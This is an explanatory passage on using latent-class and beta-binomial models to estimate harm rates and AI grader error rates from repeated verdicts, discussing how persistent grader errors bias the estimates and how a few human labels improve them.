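### Latent-class models for repeated verdicts

An evaluator can use a latent-class model to try to estimate the harm rate and the grader's error rates without human labels. The grader judges each response several times, and the evaluator counts the flags. If the example's grader made independent errors on each of ten runs, harmful responses would get about nine flags and harmless ones usually none or one, so the counts would form two clusters. The evaluator could then estimate the harm rate from the clusters' sizes and the grader's error rates from their positions.

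Three runs per response are enough in principle if the errors are independent given the true label. The evaluator must also assume that the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell from the counts which cluster is the harmful one.

Persistent errors invalidate this approach. In the extreme case, the grader gives each response the same verdict every time, so 22% of responses get ten flags and 78% get none. The model's estimates would then be a 22% harm rate and a grader error rate of zero.

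*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found much the same in real verdicts. Zhang and Martinez had seven models check answers with three prompts and two sets of questions, which gave 42 settings. The models tended to repeat their mistakes. In all 42 settings, the standard latent-class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts) missed the value based on human labels. The latent-class model also underestimated the total error rate every time, with a median shortfall of 0.31.

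Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own chance of a positive verdict. These chances follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. For example, a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses on average might almost never flag most of them but flag a few nearly every time. An extra parameter, ρ, sets how similar repeated verdicts on the same item are. At ρ = 0 the model reduces to the standard one, and at ρ = 1 repeats add no information.

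The extra parameter requires more repeats because there are now four unknowns: the harm rate, two error rates, and ρ. Four verdicts per item provide four independent pieces of information, but the equations can have two valid solutions. Zhang and Martinez prove that five verdicts are enough for almost all values of the unknowns.

On the balanced set of questions, where half the answers were correct, the new model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-labelled value in 19 of 21 settings (90%). This was largely because the intervals were wide, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.04 for the standard model. On the harder set, they contained the human-labelled value in only 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the nine settings where they missed it, the grader had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones.

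In simulations with ten verdicts per item and a known total error rate of 0.25, the beta-binomial model underestimated that rate by 0.10 at ρ = 0.75 and by 0.19 at ρ = 0.90. Doubling the number of verdicts hardly helped. Many of the real graders had correlations in this range, so even the better model may make a grader look considerably more accurate than it is.

A few human labels help more than extra repeats. In the 35 settings where the grader accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, revealing the true label for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the labelled items had almost the same share of correct answers as the full set. The labels didn't help the model identify which individual answers were correct.

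Evaluators can also apply latent-class models to verdicts from several graders. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 version assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the truth, so it fails if some responses are hard for every grader. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* relaxes this assumption by allowing errors to depend on observed features of the text, such as its length or complexity. With more than three graders, an evaluator can partly test whether the remaining errors are independent. But if all the graders make the same mistake for a reason the features don't capture, the model can still output their mistake as the true label.
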